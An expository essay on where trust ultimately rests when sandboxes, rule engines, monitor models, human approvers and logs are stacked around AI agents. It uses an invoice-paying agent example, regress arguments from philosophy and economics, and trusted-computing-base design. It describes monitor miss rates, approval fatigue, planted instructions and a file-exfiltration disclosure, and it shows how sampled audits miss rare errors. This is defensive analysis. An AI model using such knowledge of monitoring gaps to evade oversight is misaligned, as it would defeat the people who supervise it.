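# Where trust rests when checks are stacked around AI systems

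## What it means to trust a component of an AI system

An AI agent is a software system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, writes text and also takes actions, which can include sending messages, editing files, running programs or moving money. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such a system as at least one model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model tools.

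An agent works in a loop, which *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives a context made up of its instructions and the results of earlier steps. It proposes an action by writing the name of a tool and its parameters. The scaffolding executes the action and adds the result to the context, and the next step begins. Nobody fixes the sequence of actions in advance, and the context usually includes material from outsiders, such as web pages or emails, which may contain errors or planted instructions.

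Organisations surround agents with several safeguards, or layers, each meant to prevent, detect or limit harm when others fail. But every layer works only if something else works, which raises the question of what the whole stack ultimately relies on.

### The usual layers

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report by Claude's developer Anthropic on its own systems, distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it is able to do.

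A sandbox limits an agent by running its code in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, where the code can reach only certain files and network addresses. A credential broker limits the agent by holding passwords or keys and using them for the agent, which never sees them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a working example in which credentials are kept in a vault outside the sandbox, behind a proxy. When Claude calls an external tool, the proxy takes a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call itself.

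A rule engine is a conventional program that compares each proposed action with written rules and blocks any action that breaks them. A monitor is a model, program or person that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or block an action. Monitors that are models miss some cases. Anthropic reports that the automatic mode of its coding tool, which approves safer actions in the user's place, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. A log is a record of events that ideally allows additions but no changes. Human approval holds an action until a person agrees to it.

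Some of these layers prevent harm and others only detect it. A rule engine can refuse a payment, whereas a log entry only lets someone discover it afterwards. A monitor can prevent harm if it has the power to block actions. If it can only raise an alarm, its value depends on whether someone responds in time and whether the harm is reversible. NIST's guide *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) recommends that the initial lines of defence prevent loss and that later ones contain it. Designers can also make a detecting layer preventive. In Muruaga's design, the system denies any action if it cannot reach the log that stores the evidence. The drawback is that a log outage halts the agent's work.

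### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the property we care about, whether or not it deserves the trust. Unlike in ordinary speech, "trusted" here is not praise. A component is called trustworthy when there is good evidence that it can be relied on.

*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the terms "trusted" and "trustworthy" through the early decades of computer security. In the 1980s, engineers called components trustworthy when there was evidence that they could not fail in a way that violated security, while trusted components were "those that can hurt you". Gollmann argues that this vocabulary causes trouble because general readers take "trusted" as a recommendation when engineers mean that the component could do harm, and specialists also confuse the two senses.

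Work on AI agents now uses both senses of "trusted". *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls an agent trusted when its computation is isolated, its dependencies are verifiable and its actions are supervised and attributable, which is close to what "trustworthy" used to mean. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, keeps the older sense. It treats the agent as untrusted and the core program that writes the record as trusted, and assumes that this program is correct. The paper leaves a machine-checked proof of that assumption to future work.

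Relying on a component is different from having assurance about it. Reliance depends on how the system is built. If a component fails, a property that relies on it may fail too, even if nobody has noticed the connection. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated property holds. Anderson's *Security Engineering* treats it as an estimate of how likely a system is not to fail in a particular way, based on sources such as the development process, the people involved, and records of bugs and breaches.

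Reliance on a component can grow without any increase in assurance. If a company connects an old program to a second bank account without testing it again, twice as many accounts depend on the same evidence that the program works. According to NIST, people may trust things without evidence because they have no alternative, because they do not realise they need evidence, or because someone has misreported the evidence to them.

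For example, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work on a user's own computer, ran its agent's code in a virtual machine, and a proxy that Anthropic wrote checked outgoing traffic against a list of permitted destinations. The privacy of the user's files depended on both. An outside party then disclosed that files could be sent to an account that was not the user's. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", and the proxy had let through only traffic to a destination on its list. But the proxy's specification, the precise statement of what it was supposed to do, did not cover everything needed to keep the files private.

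The proxy had been a trusted component all along, since its inadequacy was enough to break the property that files stay with their owner. It was not trustworthy for that property, because evidence that it filtered destinations correctly was not evidence that files stayed with their owner. Anthropic concluded that the software a team builds itself is often the weakest part. That conclusion rests on one company's incidents, but it has a plausible explanation, which is that people have spent years trying to break widely used isolation software, while a new proxy has not been tested that way.

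### An agent that pays invoices

Companies have begun to let agents handle payments to suppliers. In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' websites (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). The pilot uses tokenised credentials, which stand in for the real payment details, and leaves invoice approval with the buyer (Radar Digital, *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents*). Payouts.com has launched agents that match invoices against purchase orders and ask a person when a decision falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*).

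A company with a fuller set of layers might receive an €18,000 invoice from a furniture supplier. The agent, running in a sandbox, reads the invoice, finds the purchase order and proposes a payment, giving the payee, account number and amount. A rule engine compares the proposal with the order and the company's file of known suppliers. A monitor model reads the whole case, including the correspondence and the agent's stated reasons. Because the sum exceeds €10,000, a person in the finance department must approve the payment. A credential broker, which holds the bank credential, then sends the instruction to the bank. A log records every step.

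Each layer has needs of its own:

- The sandbox needs isolation software that works, an operating system and hardware that behave as documented, and a configuration that leaves the agent no other route to the bank or to the broker's secrets.
- The rule engine needs correct rules, a genuine order and an accurate supplier file. It also needs every payment to pass through it, since it has no effect on a payment that takes another path.
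- The monitor needs a complete and accurate view of the case, a model capable of recognising what is wrong with it, and a working connection through which its alarm stops the payment or reaches somebody.
- The broker needs safe storage for the credential and a reliable way to tell an approved payment from an unapproved one. It depends as well on the staff who install and replace the credential.
- The log needs every other layer to report to it, and storage whose contents neither the agent nor an intruder can rewrite. *Right to History* makes part of this explicit by assuming a processor and a disk that work correctly. For detection, the log also needs a reader.
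- The approver needs a screen that shows the same payment the broker will send, enough time and knowledge to judge it, and the standing to refuse.

Human approval also depends on the rule that decides which cases reach a person. In the furniture example, the rule is based on a sum of money. Muruaga uses a score, a weighted sum of three ratings between 0 and 1: how irreversible the action is, how far its damage could spread and how sensitive the data are. An action that scores above a set threshold needs an approval that works only once and only for that exact action, with those parameters, in that session. Approval for one payment therefore can't be reused for another. But a badly chosen weight can still put an action that should be reviewed below the threshold, so that it never reaches a person.

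Human attention is harder to engineer. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic concluded that people review requests less carefully as they receive more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because it may have been right to approve most of the requests.

The rule engine reads the supplier file, the monitor may receive an extract from it, and the approver's screen probably shows the account number it contains. If a clerk mistyped that number, all three checks may let a payment go to a stranger. The file itself depends on the clerk, on whoever checks the clerk's entries and on the database that stores them, so listing the dependencies leads to a regress.

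### Trust for a stated property

Whether a component is trusted depends on the property in question. Three properties matter to the furniture buyer, and each relies on a different group of components. Engineers call each group the trusted computing base for that property.

Suppose the company wants no payment to go to an unknown account. It then has to trust the supplier file, the rule engine, the broker and whatever forces payments to pass through them. It does not have to trust the agent, because the rule engine will refuse an account that is missing from the file even if the agent misreads the invoice or follows an instruction that a fraudster planted there. The monitor and the approver may catch a mistake by the rule engine, but they are not needed for this property as long as the engine and the file are right.

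Keeping the bank credential secret depends on the broker, the sandbox that separates the agent from the broker's storage, and the staff who handle the credential, but not on the rule engine. It also depends on the log, which helps to detect bad payments. If the log copies the broker's messages to the bank in full, it may store the credential too, and the credential could then leak from the log.

The company also wants to avoid unwise purchases. Suppose the chairs arrived with cracked frames, and a sensible clerk would have withheld payment. The payment still passes the rule engine because the order is genuine, the account is known and the amount matches. Only the agent, the monitor and the approver could catch the problem, and the approver doesn't see payments below €10,000. Muruaga describes the same limit in the *Bounded Agents* design, which restricts the authority an agent can exercise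 but does not determine "whether a single authorized action is the right one".

Whether language models belong among the trusted components depends on the property, which explains why two papers appear to disagree. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the audit system inside the trusted computing base, and leaves language models and classifiers outside. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) holds that the trusted computing base of an agentic system is built on language models, and that nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy correctly. The first arrangement is achievable for unknown accounts, because a short rule can express the property, but not for unwise purchases, where the second description fits.

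*AOS* concedes that some policies need a classifier's judgement, for instance about what kind of data a document contains, and that the fixed rules then govern only what happens after the verdict. The paper still places the classifier outside the trusted base. But by the definition of a trusted component, the classifier belongs inside the base for any property that a wrong verdict can break.

Designers can use the same idea to keep trust narrow. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a scheme for linking the security checks around an agent, a cryptographic key "is trusted only for its configured role". In the invoice system, the key that the rule engine uses to sign "this payment matches its order" would not authorize adding a supplier. But the paper also states that if an attacker gains a key that the system accepts as an original source of authority, every guarantee that depends on that key fails.

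Evidence that a component is trustworthy also has a limited scope. NIST warns that an element that is trustworthy for one set of requirements and assumptions is not necessarily trustworthy for another, and that a change in either calls for a fresh assessment. Either can change without anyone modifying the component. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies authority as the biggest risk from finance agents, when a single agent can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. If the furniture buyer's agent is given permission to add suppliers, the rule engine will still compare account numbers with the file exactly as it did in every test, but the agent will now be writing that file.

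## The regress of checks and the ways it can end

The furniture buyer can ask a second clerk to check the supplier file, but then has to wonder about the second clerk. The argument behind that worry has four premises:

1. Any safeguard can fail.
2. Relying on a safeguard needs a reason to believe that it works.
3. That reason appeals to another component or person, such as a test program, an auditor or a vendor's certificate.
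4. The other component or person can fail too, so the second premise applies to it as well.

Together they produce an infinite regress, a series with a beginning but no end, in which each member gives rise to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* explains that a regress can be objectionable in itself or can reveal some other defect. With stacked checks, the defect is that every level gives only conditional assurance. The rule engine protects the company if the file is right, and the file is right if the clerk was careful, but adding more conditions of this kind never establishes that the payment is safe.

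The first premise is hard to deny. The second can be rejected, but the company then relies on its clerk without assurance, as many companies do. The third is the most open to dispute. A safeguard can't easily provide evidence that it works, because a self-test that has broken along with everything else may still report success. But some evidence seems to come from direct observation rather than another safeguard, as when someone opens a drawer and counts the cash.

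### Making a check work and believing that it works

The argument mixes two questions. The first is about enforcement, or what makes the approver read the invoice. If a supervisor does, something must then make the supervisor supervise. The second is about justification, or why anyone should believe that the approver reads it. Answering one question may not answer the other. An approver may be conscientious even though nobody has evidence of it, and a company may have excellent evidence that its approver clicks "yes" without looking.

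A mechanism can end the regress of enforcement without ending the regress of reasons for trusting the mechanism. Hurwicz (2007), in his economics Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, mentions devices in car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Such a device needs no guard or motive, but the owner still needs a reason to think the blades come up when they should. Similarly, a rule engine refuses a payment because the operating system runs its code, the operating system works because the processor does, and below the processor there is only physics. Someone must still have grounds for believing that the engine's rules are right and that the processor matches its design.

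### Foundation, circle and endless chain

Philosophers have argued about the justification regress since antiquity. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, take their statement of it from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic whose arguments later writers credited to Agrippa. If people are asked why they believe something, then asked for the reason behind each reason they give, they can stop at a reason they merely assume, return to one they have already given, or continue forever. Sextus thought all three were failures and recommended suspending judgement, but later philosophers defended each of them.

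The regress can end at a **foundation**. Aristotle, Descartes and Hume all held that some beliefs need no support from further beliefs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*. Descartes started from "I am, I exist", and Hume from facts present to memory or the senses. The counterpart in system design is a root of trust, a component or party that the system relies on but does not check. It might be a key built into a chip, a short program or the company's owner.

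The standard objection is that the stopping place is arbitrary. Any good reason to stop at a particular point is another link, so the chain hasn't stopped. Engineers can partly answer this, because a component that nothing checks while the system runs may still have been examined thoroughly beforehand. People can read a short program line by line, which is one reason to keep the foundation small. But their reading is evidence from outside the system, and we then have to ask how careful they were.

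The regress can end in **a circle**. If A supports B and B supports A, neither is better justified than before. Laurence BonJour defended a more plausible version in 1985, in which beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent set. Accountants do something similar when they compare a company's ledger with the bank's statement and the supplier's records. None of the three is the foundation, but records kept by different people are unlikely to agree on a wrong figure by accident.

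That evidence is useful only to the extent that the records could have disagreed. The three checks that missed the mistyped account number would all agree, because they took the number from the same file.

**An endless chain.** Klein is the main defender of infinitism, the view that justification is an endless chain in which every reason needs another. His *Infinitism* describes the obvious worry that giving a reason would then seem to gain nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, infinitists admit that every chain anyone actually recites comes to an end, but they deny that the last reason is immune to challenge. They also hold that citing a reason can strengthen a belief before anyone has defended the reason itself. An organisation run on this principle would exempt no component from audit. It would stop checking at some level on any given day, and go one level further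 whenever somebody raised a serious doubt.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg add a mathematical argument, that the importance of the foundation dwindles as the chain lengthens when each reason makes the next claim only more probable. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a check works with probability 0.95 if the check above it works, and with probability 0.60 if that one has failed. The probability that the first check works is then

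P(first works) = 0.60 + 0.35 × P(second works).

The same formula gives the second check's probability in terms of the third's, and so on, so each further level multiplies the top check's influence by 0.35. If the top check is five levels up, its influence is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%, so someone certain that it works and someone certain that it is broken would differ by only half a percentage point about the first check. If the chain never ends, the probability settles at 0.60/0.65, or about 92%, even though no check serves as a foundation.

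This answers the claim that an endless chain can't justify anything, but it helps system designers less than it might seem to. Somebody needs a reason to believe the 0.60 and the 0.95, so the regress starts again with those figures. The fading also depends on checks that often work even when the one above them has failed. If a failure above always disables the check below, the 0.60 becomes 0, and the probability for the first check is 0.95⁵, or 77%, of whatever the probability is at the top, so if the top check has certainly failed, all the others have too. Security systems often work this way, as with the signing keys in the *CONTINUITY* scheme.

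### Guardians with interests of their own

Economists have mostly studied the enforcement regress, and they assume that guards may have reasons not to do their job. Hurwicz begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who observed that a husband gains little by putting his wife under guard if he can't trust the guards. Adding more guards to watch the first ones only repeats the problem, and an infinite supply of them "is not usually available".

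Hurwicz distinguishes the game that rule-makers want people to play, which contains only legal moves, from the true game, which also contains illegal moves such as taking a bribe or signing a form unread. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. This distinction matters for diagrams of payment systems, which normally show only the legal moves. A proof that everyone does best by following the procedure is of little use unless it also considers the option of skipping the procedure.

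Hurwicz describes several ways the chain can end with people. It can end with "intervenors", whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in those below them. Hurwicz thinks such people are rare but do exist. It can also end with voters. If elected supervisors ignore corrupt inspectors, the citizens the inspectors were meant to protect can vote the supervisors out. Ambition alone may also be enough. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up through their superiors, until senior judicial officials arranged a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

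In each of these cases, the chain ends with somebody who has a reason to care about the result. For the furniture buyer, that might be the owner, whose money is at risk. But voters can only punish a scandal they have heard about, and the owner can only act after learning that €18,000 went to a stranger.

Hurwicz also describes three guards who check each other in a circle. The first looks after the treasure, the second checks the first, the third checks the second, and the first checks the third. Hurwicz writes that this works if watching someone makes them truthful, but that condition assumes away most of the difficulty.

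Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that guards in a circle have indirect power over the people who check them, which invites collusion. The paper instead models a straight chain, in which the first monitor can pay to investigate a possible crime and can make an accusation, the second can investigate that accusation, and so on. The monitors care only about money. Investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, and a monitor who finds it can take money from the culprit to keep quiet.

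To resist that bribe, a monitor needs a reward for reporting at least as large as the fine the culprit would escape. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. Only the threat of a heavier fine, imposed if the next monitor reports the false accusation, can remove that temptation, and the next monitor then needs a reward at least as large as the heavier fine. Strulovici proved that the rewards must grow by at least a constant factor at each step, so they eventually exceed any limit. For instance, if an investigation costs a tenth of the largest possible reward and succeeds 80% of the time, each reward must be at least 2% larger than the one before.

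Cutting the chain short doesn't help, because nobody checks the last monitor, so it has no reason to investigate. The monitor before it can then make accusations without risk, and the whole chain unravels back to the start. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards have a limit and neighbours can collude.

The result concerns people without scruples. The employee who edits a rule engine's rules can take a bribe, even though the engine can't. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, as Hurwicz's intervenors do. These people are a foundation in the philosophical sense, but the model provides no way to identify them.

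### Giving a monitor a reason to look

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, found a way to motivate a monitor whose work nobody else can observe. An earlier working paper, Rahman (2010), explains it with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the cash in the till herself, so she hires Bob to compare it with the night's bills and report any mismatch.

The obvious contracts don't give Bob a reason to count. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

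Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights, and only if he reports none on the others. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

The payments depend on how often Ann sets the test. Rahman derives them for a worker and a monitor, but they also apply to a person who reviews invoices. Suppose that checking an invoice properly takes the reviewer €1 worth of effort, and that the company plants a false invoice one time in ten. Under Rahman's formula, the company pays the reviewer 1/0.9, or about €1.11, for correctly passing a genuine invoice, and 1/0.1, or €10, for correctly stopping a planted one. It pays nothing for a wrong answer.

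A reviewer who looks earns 0.9 × €1.11 + 0.1 × €10 = €2 on average and spends €1 of effort, which leaves €1. A reviewer who passes everything unread earns 0.9 × €1.11 = €1, and one who stops everything unread earns 0.1 × €10 = €1. Looking is therefore as good as not looking at these rates, and raising both payments by any equal proportion makes looking better.

If the company plants a false invoice only one time in a thousand, the reward for catching it rises to €1,000. Rahman acknowledges that the nearly ideal arrangement, with hardly any testing or monitoring, requires unlimited payments, and treats it as a theoretical benchmark.

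Ann can deter Bob from shortcuts that would change his reports, and nobody has to watch for the others because they do no harm. Suppose Bob replaces careful counting with another method. If the new method changes his reports in any circumstances that Ann can create, she can create them and make the method unprofitable. If it never changes the pattern of reports, whatever anybody else does, it detects theft exactly as well as careful counting, and Ann has no reason to object. Bob might then find a still easier method, to which the same reasoning applies. Since he has only a finite number of methods, the sequence ends at one that still detects theft and that he has no incentive to abandon.

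Organisations used planted tests long before Rahman analysed them. The working paper mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens, and that police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, some of the images that workers rate are of known quality.

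The scheme has weak points. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by honestly reporting the mismatch, so Ann would have to follow up his reports of missing money. The tests must also stay secret. In the version with a worker, the employer sometimes tells the worker to slack off as a test, and the worker could warn the monitor. Rahman concedes that such collusion defeats the contract, though the two may choose not to talk. Ann must also remember and truthfully report when she took the money, and pay what she owes. Rahman's model assumes that the contract binds the employer and that the secret instructions can be verified afterwards. The regress ends with Ann, who is the root of trust for Bob's work.

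A monitor model isn't paid, so planted invoices don't give it a motive to look for fraud. They can still give the company a reason to believe that the model detects fraud, so the test now addresses the justification question instead of the enforcement question. If the model stops all of 300 planted invoices, the company can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of invoices of that kind. The result is little evidence about frauds that nobody thought of planting.

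### Guardians who need guardians

Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, studied what happens when institutions add guardians. People in modern societies depend on strangers whom they can neither choose well nor supervise, such as fund managers and surgeons. They therefore rely on a second set of strangers, including licensing boards, auditors, rating agencies and insurers. But these guardians also know more than the people they protect and work out of their sight, so they have the same opportunities for carelessness and fraud. Shapiro concludes that the guardians are themselves guarded by trust.

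Shapiro goes further than the regress argument and argues that an added guardian can make things worse. Insurance against a dishonest employee may lead a firm to relax its own controls. An auditor's approval is valuable, so swindlers try to obtain it, and customers who see it stop asking questions. An accounting firm that earns half its revenue from one client may be unable to afford an honest report on that client. In the invoice system, the approver could likewise treat a green mark from the monitor as permission not to read, which would leave the company with one working check instead of two.

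Controls can also damage the work they protect. A company that forbids its staff to use judgement prevents them from misusing it, but also loses the judgement it hired them for. A purchasing agent that may pay only invoices matching an order to the cent will never overpay, but it will also refuse a legitimate invoice that includes an unexpected delivery charge.

Shapiro still sees some value in guardians, because when one fails, an overlapping one may catch the problem, although the failure can also spread through institutions that depend on each other. Shapiro also asks why people abuse trust so rarely when they have so many chances, and leaves the question open. Most of the article's evidence consists of examples from American finance and the professions, chosen to illustrate the argument. These examples support the claim that added guardians can backfire, but they are weaker support for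 any estimate of how often that happens.

### Does the regress shrink as it goes up?

A manager may reply that the regress is harmless because each level has less to check than the one below. Suppose the monitor gives 10,000 verdicts a day and auditors re-examine a random 2% of them, or 200 cases. A senior auditor who re-examines 2% of those has four. Even if the levels went on forever, the total would be 10,000 × (1 + 0.02 + 0.0004 + …), or about 10,204 examinations, which is only about 2% more than the monitor does alone.

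This is correct about cost. It doesn't settle the enforcement question, because the chain in Strulovici's model fails even though every monitor has only one case to examine. It also doesn't settle the justification question, which depends on what an audit of 2% can find.

If an audit picks each verdict with probability 0.02, it misses any particular bad verdict with probability 0.98. It misses all of *n* bad verdicts with probability 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

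| Bad verdicts among those audited | Chance that the audit picks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 148 | 95% |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad verdict they see. If they recognise half, the 87% falls to 63%.

Sampling is therefore good at finding common faults. If an update to the monitor causes 100 wrong verdicts a day, the auditors will probably notice on the first day and almost certainly by the second. But the audit has a 98% chance of missing a single bad verdict that sends the company's reserves to a stranger. If such an error happens once a year, there is an 82% chance that ten years of audits will miss all of them. Even when an audit does find one, the money will usually be gone already.

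A long record of clean audits is good evidence that the rate of errors is tiny, but it can't show that there were none, which matters when a single error could be catastrophic. If a year's 3.65 million verdicts included 148 bad ones, the audits would still have a 5% chance of finding none.

Random audits can also deter people, though no penalty deters a software fault. The economist Gary Becker, whose work Rahman builds on, pointed out that a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught. But if that chance is 2%, the penalty has to exceed 50 times the gain. For an €18,000 invoice, that is €900,000, more than most clerks could ever pay.

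Planted tests fill part of the gap. A random sample of 200 verdicts may contain no fraudulent invoices, and then it can't show whether the monitor recognises fraud. The company can plant as many bad cases as it wants, but only of kinds that somebody has imagined, and these are unlikely to include an unprecedented catastrophe.

The company can also stop sampling evenly. If 50 payments a day exceed €100,000, the auditors can examine all 50 before the money leaves, plus 150 of the others, with no more work than before. Every bad verdict on a large payment then gets a second look. However, the company must now also trust the rule that sorts payments by size, and the arrangement protects only against disasters that look large beforehand. If an agent changes a supplier's account number in a €40 invoice, and later payments to that supplier rely on the change, the audit has about a 1.5% chance of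 picking that first invoice, which is lower than under even sampling.

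## The trusted computing base and why it should be small

Since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, security specialists have tried to make the foundation of a system small enough to examine thoroughly.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel that studied computer security for the Air Force. (James P. Anderson is not Ross Anderson, who wrote *Security Engineering*.) The panel worried most about malicious users with legitimate accounts, who could run their own programs on a machine that also held other people's secrets. Guarded doors offer no protection against someone who has already logged in. Only the operating system kept users' programs apart, and every known team that had tested such a system by trying to break in had succeeded. Anderson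 noted that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the team might have missed flaws.

The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor allows only the kinds of access that a list grants to the user running the program, such as reading a file without changing it. Unlike a monitor that watches an agent, a reference monitor doesn't assess whether an action looks suspicious.

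Anderson gave three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- They must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter the checks could give itself access to anything.
- They must always be invoked. If designers exempt some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements as well.
- They must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In the study's second volume, Anderson equates this with being capable of being proved correct.

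A Honeywell computer of the time shows how the requirements work together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III is counted as part of the checking mechanism, the mechanism contains 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

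Even a perfect reference monitor relies on things outside it. Anderson's scheme assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the machine, and that the hardware works. The people who build the monitor also need some assurance that nobody has tampered with their compiler, the program that translates their code into machine instructions.

### From the monitor to the trusted computing base

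Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) explains why security mechanisms in particular should be small. Ordinary use reveals most faults in ordinary software, but it rarely reveals a missing security check, because honest users don't attempt what the check should prevent. If a rule engine skipped the account check for invoices in Danish kroner, honest Danish suppliers would never notice. People therefore have to look for such faults by reading the code line by line, which works only if the design is small and simple.

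Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended giving every program the fewest privileges it needs. This limits the damage from an error and leaves auditors fewer programs to examine. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact. A fault may appear only when two particular programs run together, and ten programs form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950.

Two of their other principles apply directly to a payment system. The first is to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. If a clerk leaves a supplier off a list of permitted accounts, the supplier complains and the clerk corrects the list, but if the clerk leaves a fraudster off a list of forbidden accounts, the money goes out and perhaps nobody notices. The second is to check every access and be wary of relying on remembered results of earlier checks. If the rule engine clears a supplier's account on Monday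 and the company strikes off the supplier on Tuesday, Monday's result shouldn't allow a payment on Wednesday.

They found a regress here too. To learn whether a person can read a file, you have to ask whether that person has permission, whether they can change the permissions, and then whether they can change who may change them. The furniture buyer has to ask the same questions about its supplier file.

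In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued the Orange Book, a set of criteria for evaluating the security of computer systems. It used the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. Designers had to arrange the system so that protection didn't depend on trusting anything outside the base. The Orange Book also notes that the base depends on people, since it can't enforce the policy correctly if an administrator enters the wrong clearance for a user.

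The new term, "trusted computing base", covered systems whose checking mechanism was too large to meet Anderson's size requirement. Every system that enforces a policy has a trusted computing base, which can range from a small kernel to nearly the whole system. When developers add security to a finished product, the base tends to spread across most of it. Evaluators then have to rely on tests, which can't cover every case, so the Orange Book restricted such products to its lower grades. For the higher grades, developers had to keep modules irrelevant to protection out of the base.

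### A test for membership

A component belongs to the trusted computing base for a property if and only if the property can fail when that component behaves as badly as its powers allow and everything else works as intended.

The test depends on what a component can reach, whatever its job is, because a component behaving as badly as possible may do things unrelated to its purpose. A spelling checker that can only underline words can't harm the company's bank account. But if the same checker runs inside the credential broker's program, with access to the broker's memory, it could send the bank credential to a stranger.

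Suppose the furniture buyer's broker sends a payment only after the rule engine has signed it, and the agent has no other route to the bank. The company wants money to go only to suppliers it has vetted, and it wants to pay every valid invoice on time. Saltzer and Schroeder count preventing legitimate use as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information.

| Component and its worst behaviour | Could money go to an unvetted account? | Could a valid invoice go unpaid? |
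|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes bad payments, or none | No | Yes |
| Monitor passes everything, or blocks everything | No | Yes |
| Approver agrees to everything, or refuses everything | No | Yes |
| Rule engine signs everything, or nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk enters false accounts, or deletes real ones | Yes | Yes |
| Broker pays anyone, or no one | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox lets the agent's code reach the broker, or stops running | Yes | Yes |
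| Log loses or alters its entries | No | No |

The agent, the monitor and the approver are outside the base for vetted accounts but inside it for punctual payment. Adding another approver may catch some mistakes, but it also adds another possible cause of late payment. Whether the log is in the base for punctual payment depends on the design. It would be in Muruaga's system, which does not act when it can't reach the log.

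What belongs in the trusted base also depends on the exact wording of the property. If the company required only that money go to accounts in the supplier file, the clerk would be outside the base, because any account the clerk entered would be in the file. But the company wants the accounts to belong to vetted suppliers, so it has to trust the clerk and the program that edits the file. Anderson likewise expected the core of a secure system to include the programs for maintaining permissions, since permissions would change often.

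Testing components one at a time can miss failures that involve more than one of them. Suppose two directors must both sign before anyone can add a supplier. Neither can add a false account alone, so the test places both outside the base, although together they could break the property. A careful designer therefore also tests pairs and larger groups.

Finally, the table omits what the components run on. The rule engine may be only 300 lines long, but if it runs on a general-purpose operating system, the trusted base also includes that system's kernel, which can change the engine's memory and may contain millions of lines. The company can shrink the base by running the engine and broker on a separate machine with a much smaller operating system.

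### seL4

The seL4 kernel follows this approach. It is a microkernel, an operating-system core that does only the most basic jobs, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a practitioner's blog post, presents seL4 as the case in which designers took the principles of the 1970s all the way to mathematical proof.

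A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed the first proof in 2009. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is closer to the machine's instructions. The team wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request. They then proved, with software that checked each step, that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't permit. The proof rules out whole classes of faults, including writing past the end of a reserved area of memory.

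The proof took about 20 person-years. About 11 went into work specific to this kernel, and the rest went into reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken a little over two person-years. At that rate, a team couldn't have considered verifying a system of several hundred thousand lines, so the proof was possible only because the kernel was small.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the assembly code was correct and that the hardware behaved as documented. It also assumed that the boot code, which runs when the machine starts, left the kernel in a correct initial state. Researchers later checked the compiled program against the C code for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler on those processors.

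People also have to judge whether the specification describes what they want. The seL4 team later proved that, with properly configured permissions, the specification prevents programs from changing or reading data without authorisation. For the furniture buyer, such a kernel could stop the agent's code from altering the rule engine. It could not detect that a clerk had mistyped an account number, because its specification does not cover suppliers.

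With the proof, the company no longer has to trust more than 9,000 lines of code, but it still has to trust a specification, a proof checker, the hardware and the proof's other assumptions. This is an improvement if those things have had more scrutiny than the code, or are easier to scrutinise.

A proof also applies to one specific program, so the company needs to know that this program is the one running. Unmitigated Risk points out that a small, well-examined service is no better than a large one if somebody can replace it with a lookalike. The post recommends hardware that can attest to which program it is running, so the company also has to rely on the hardware and its maker.

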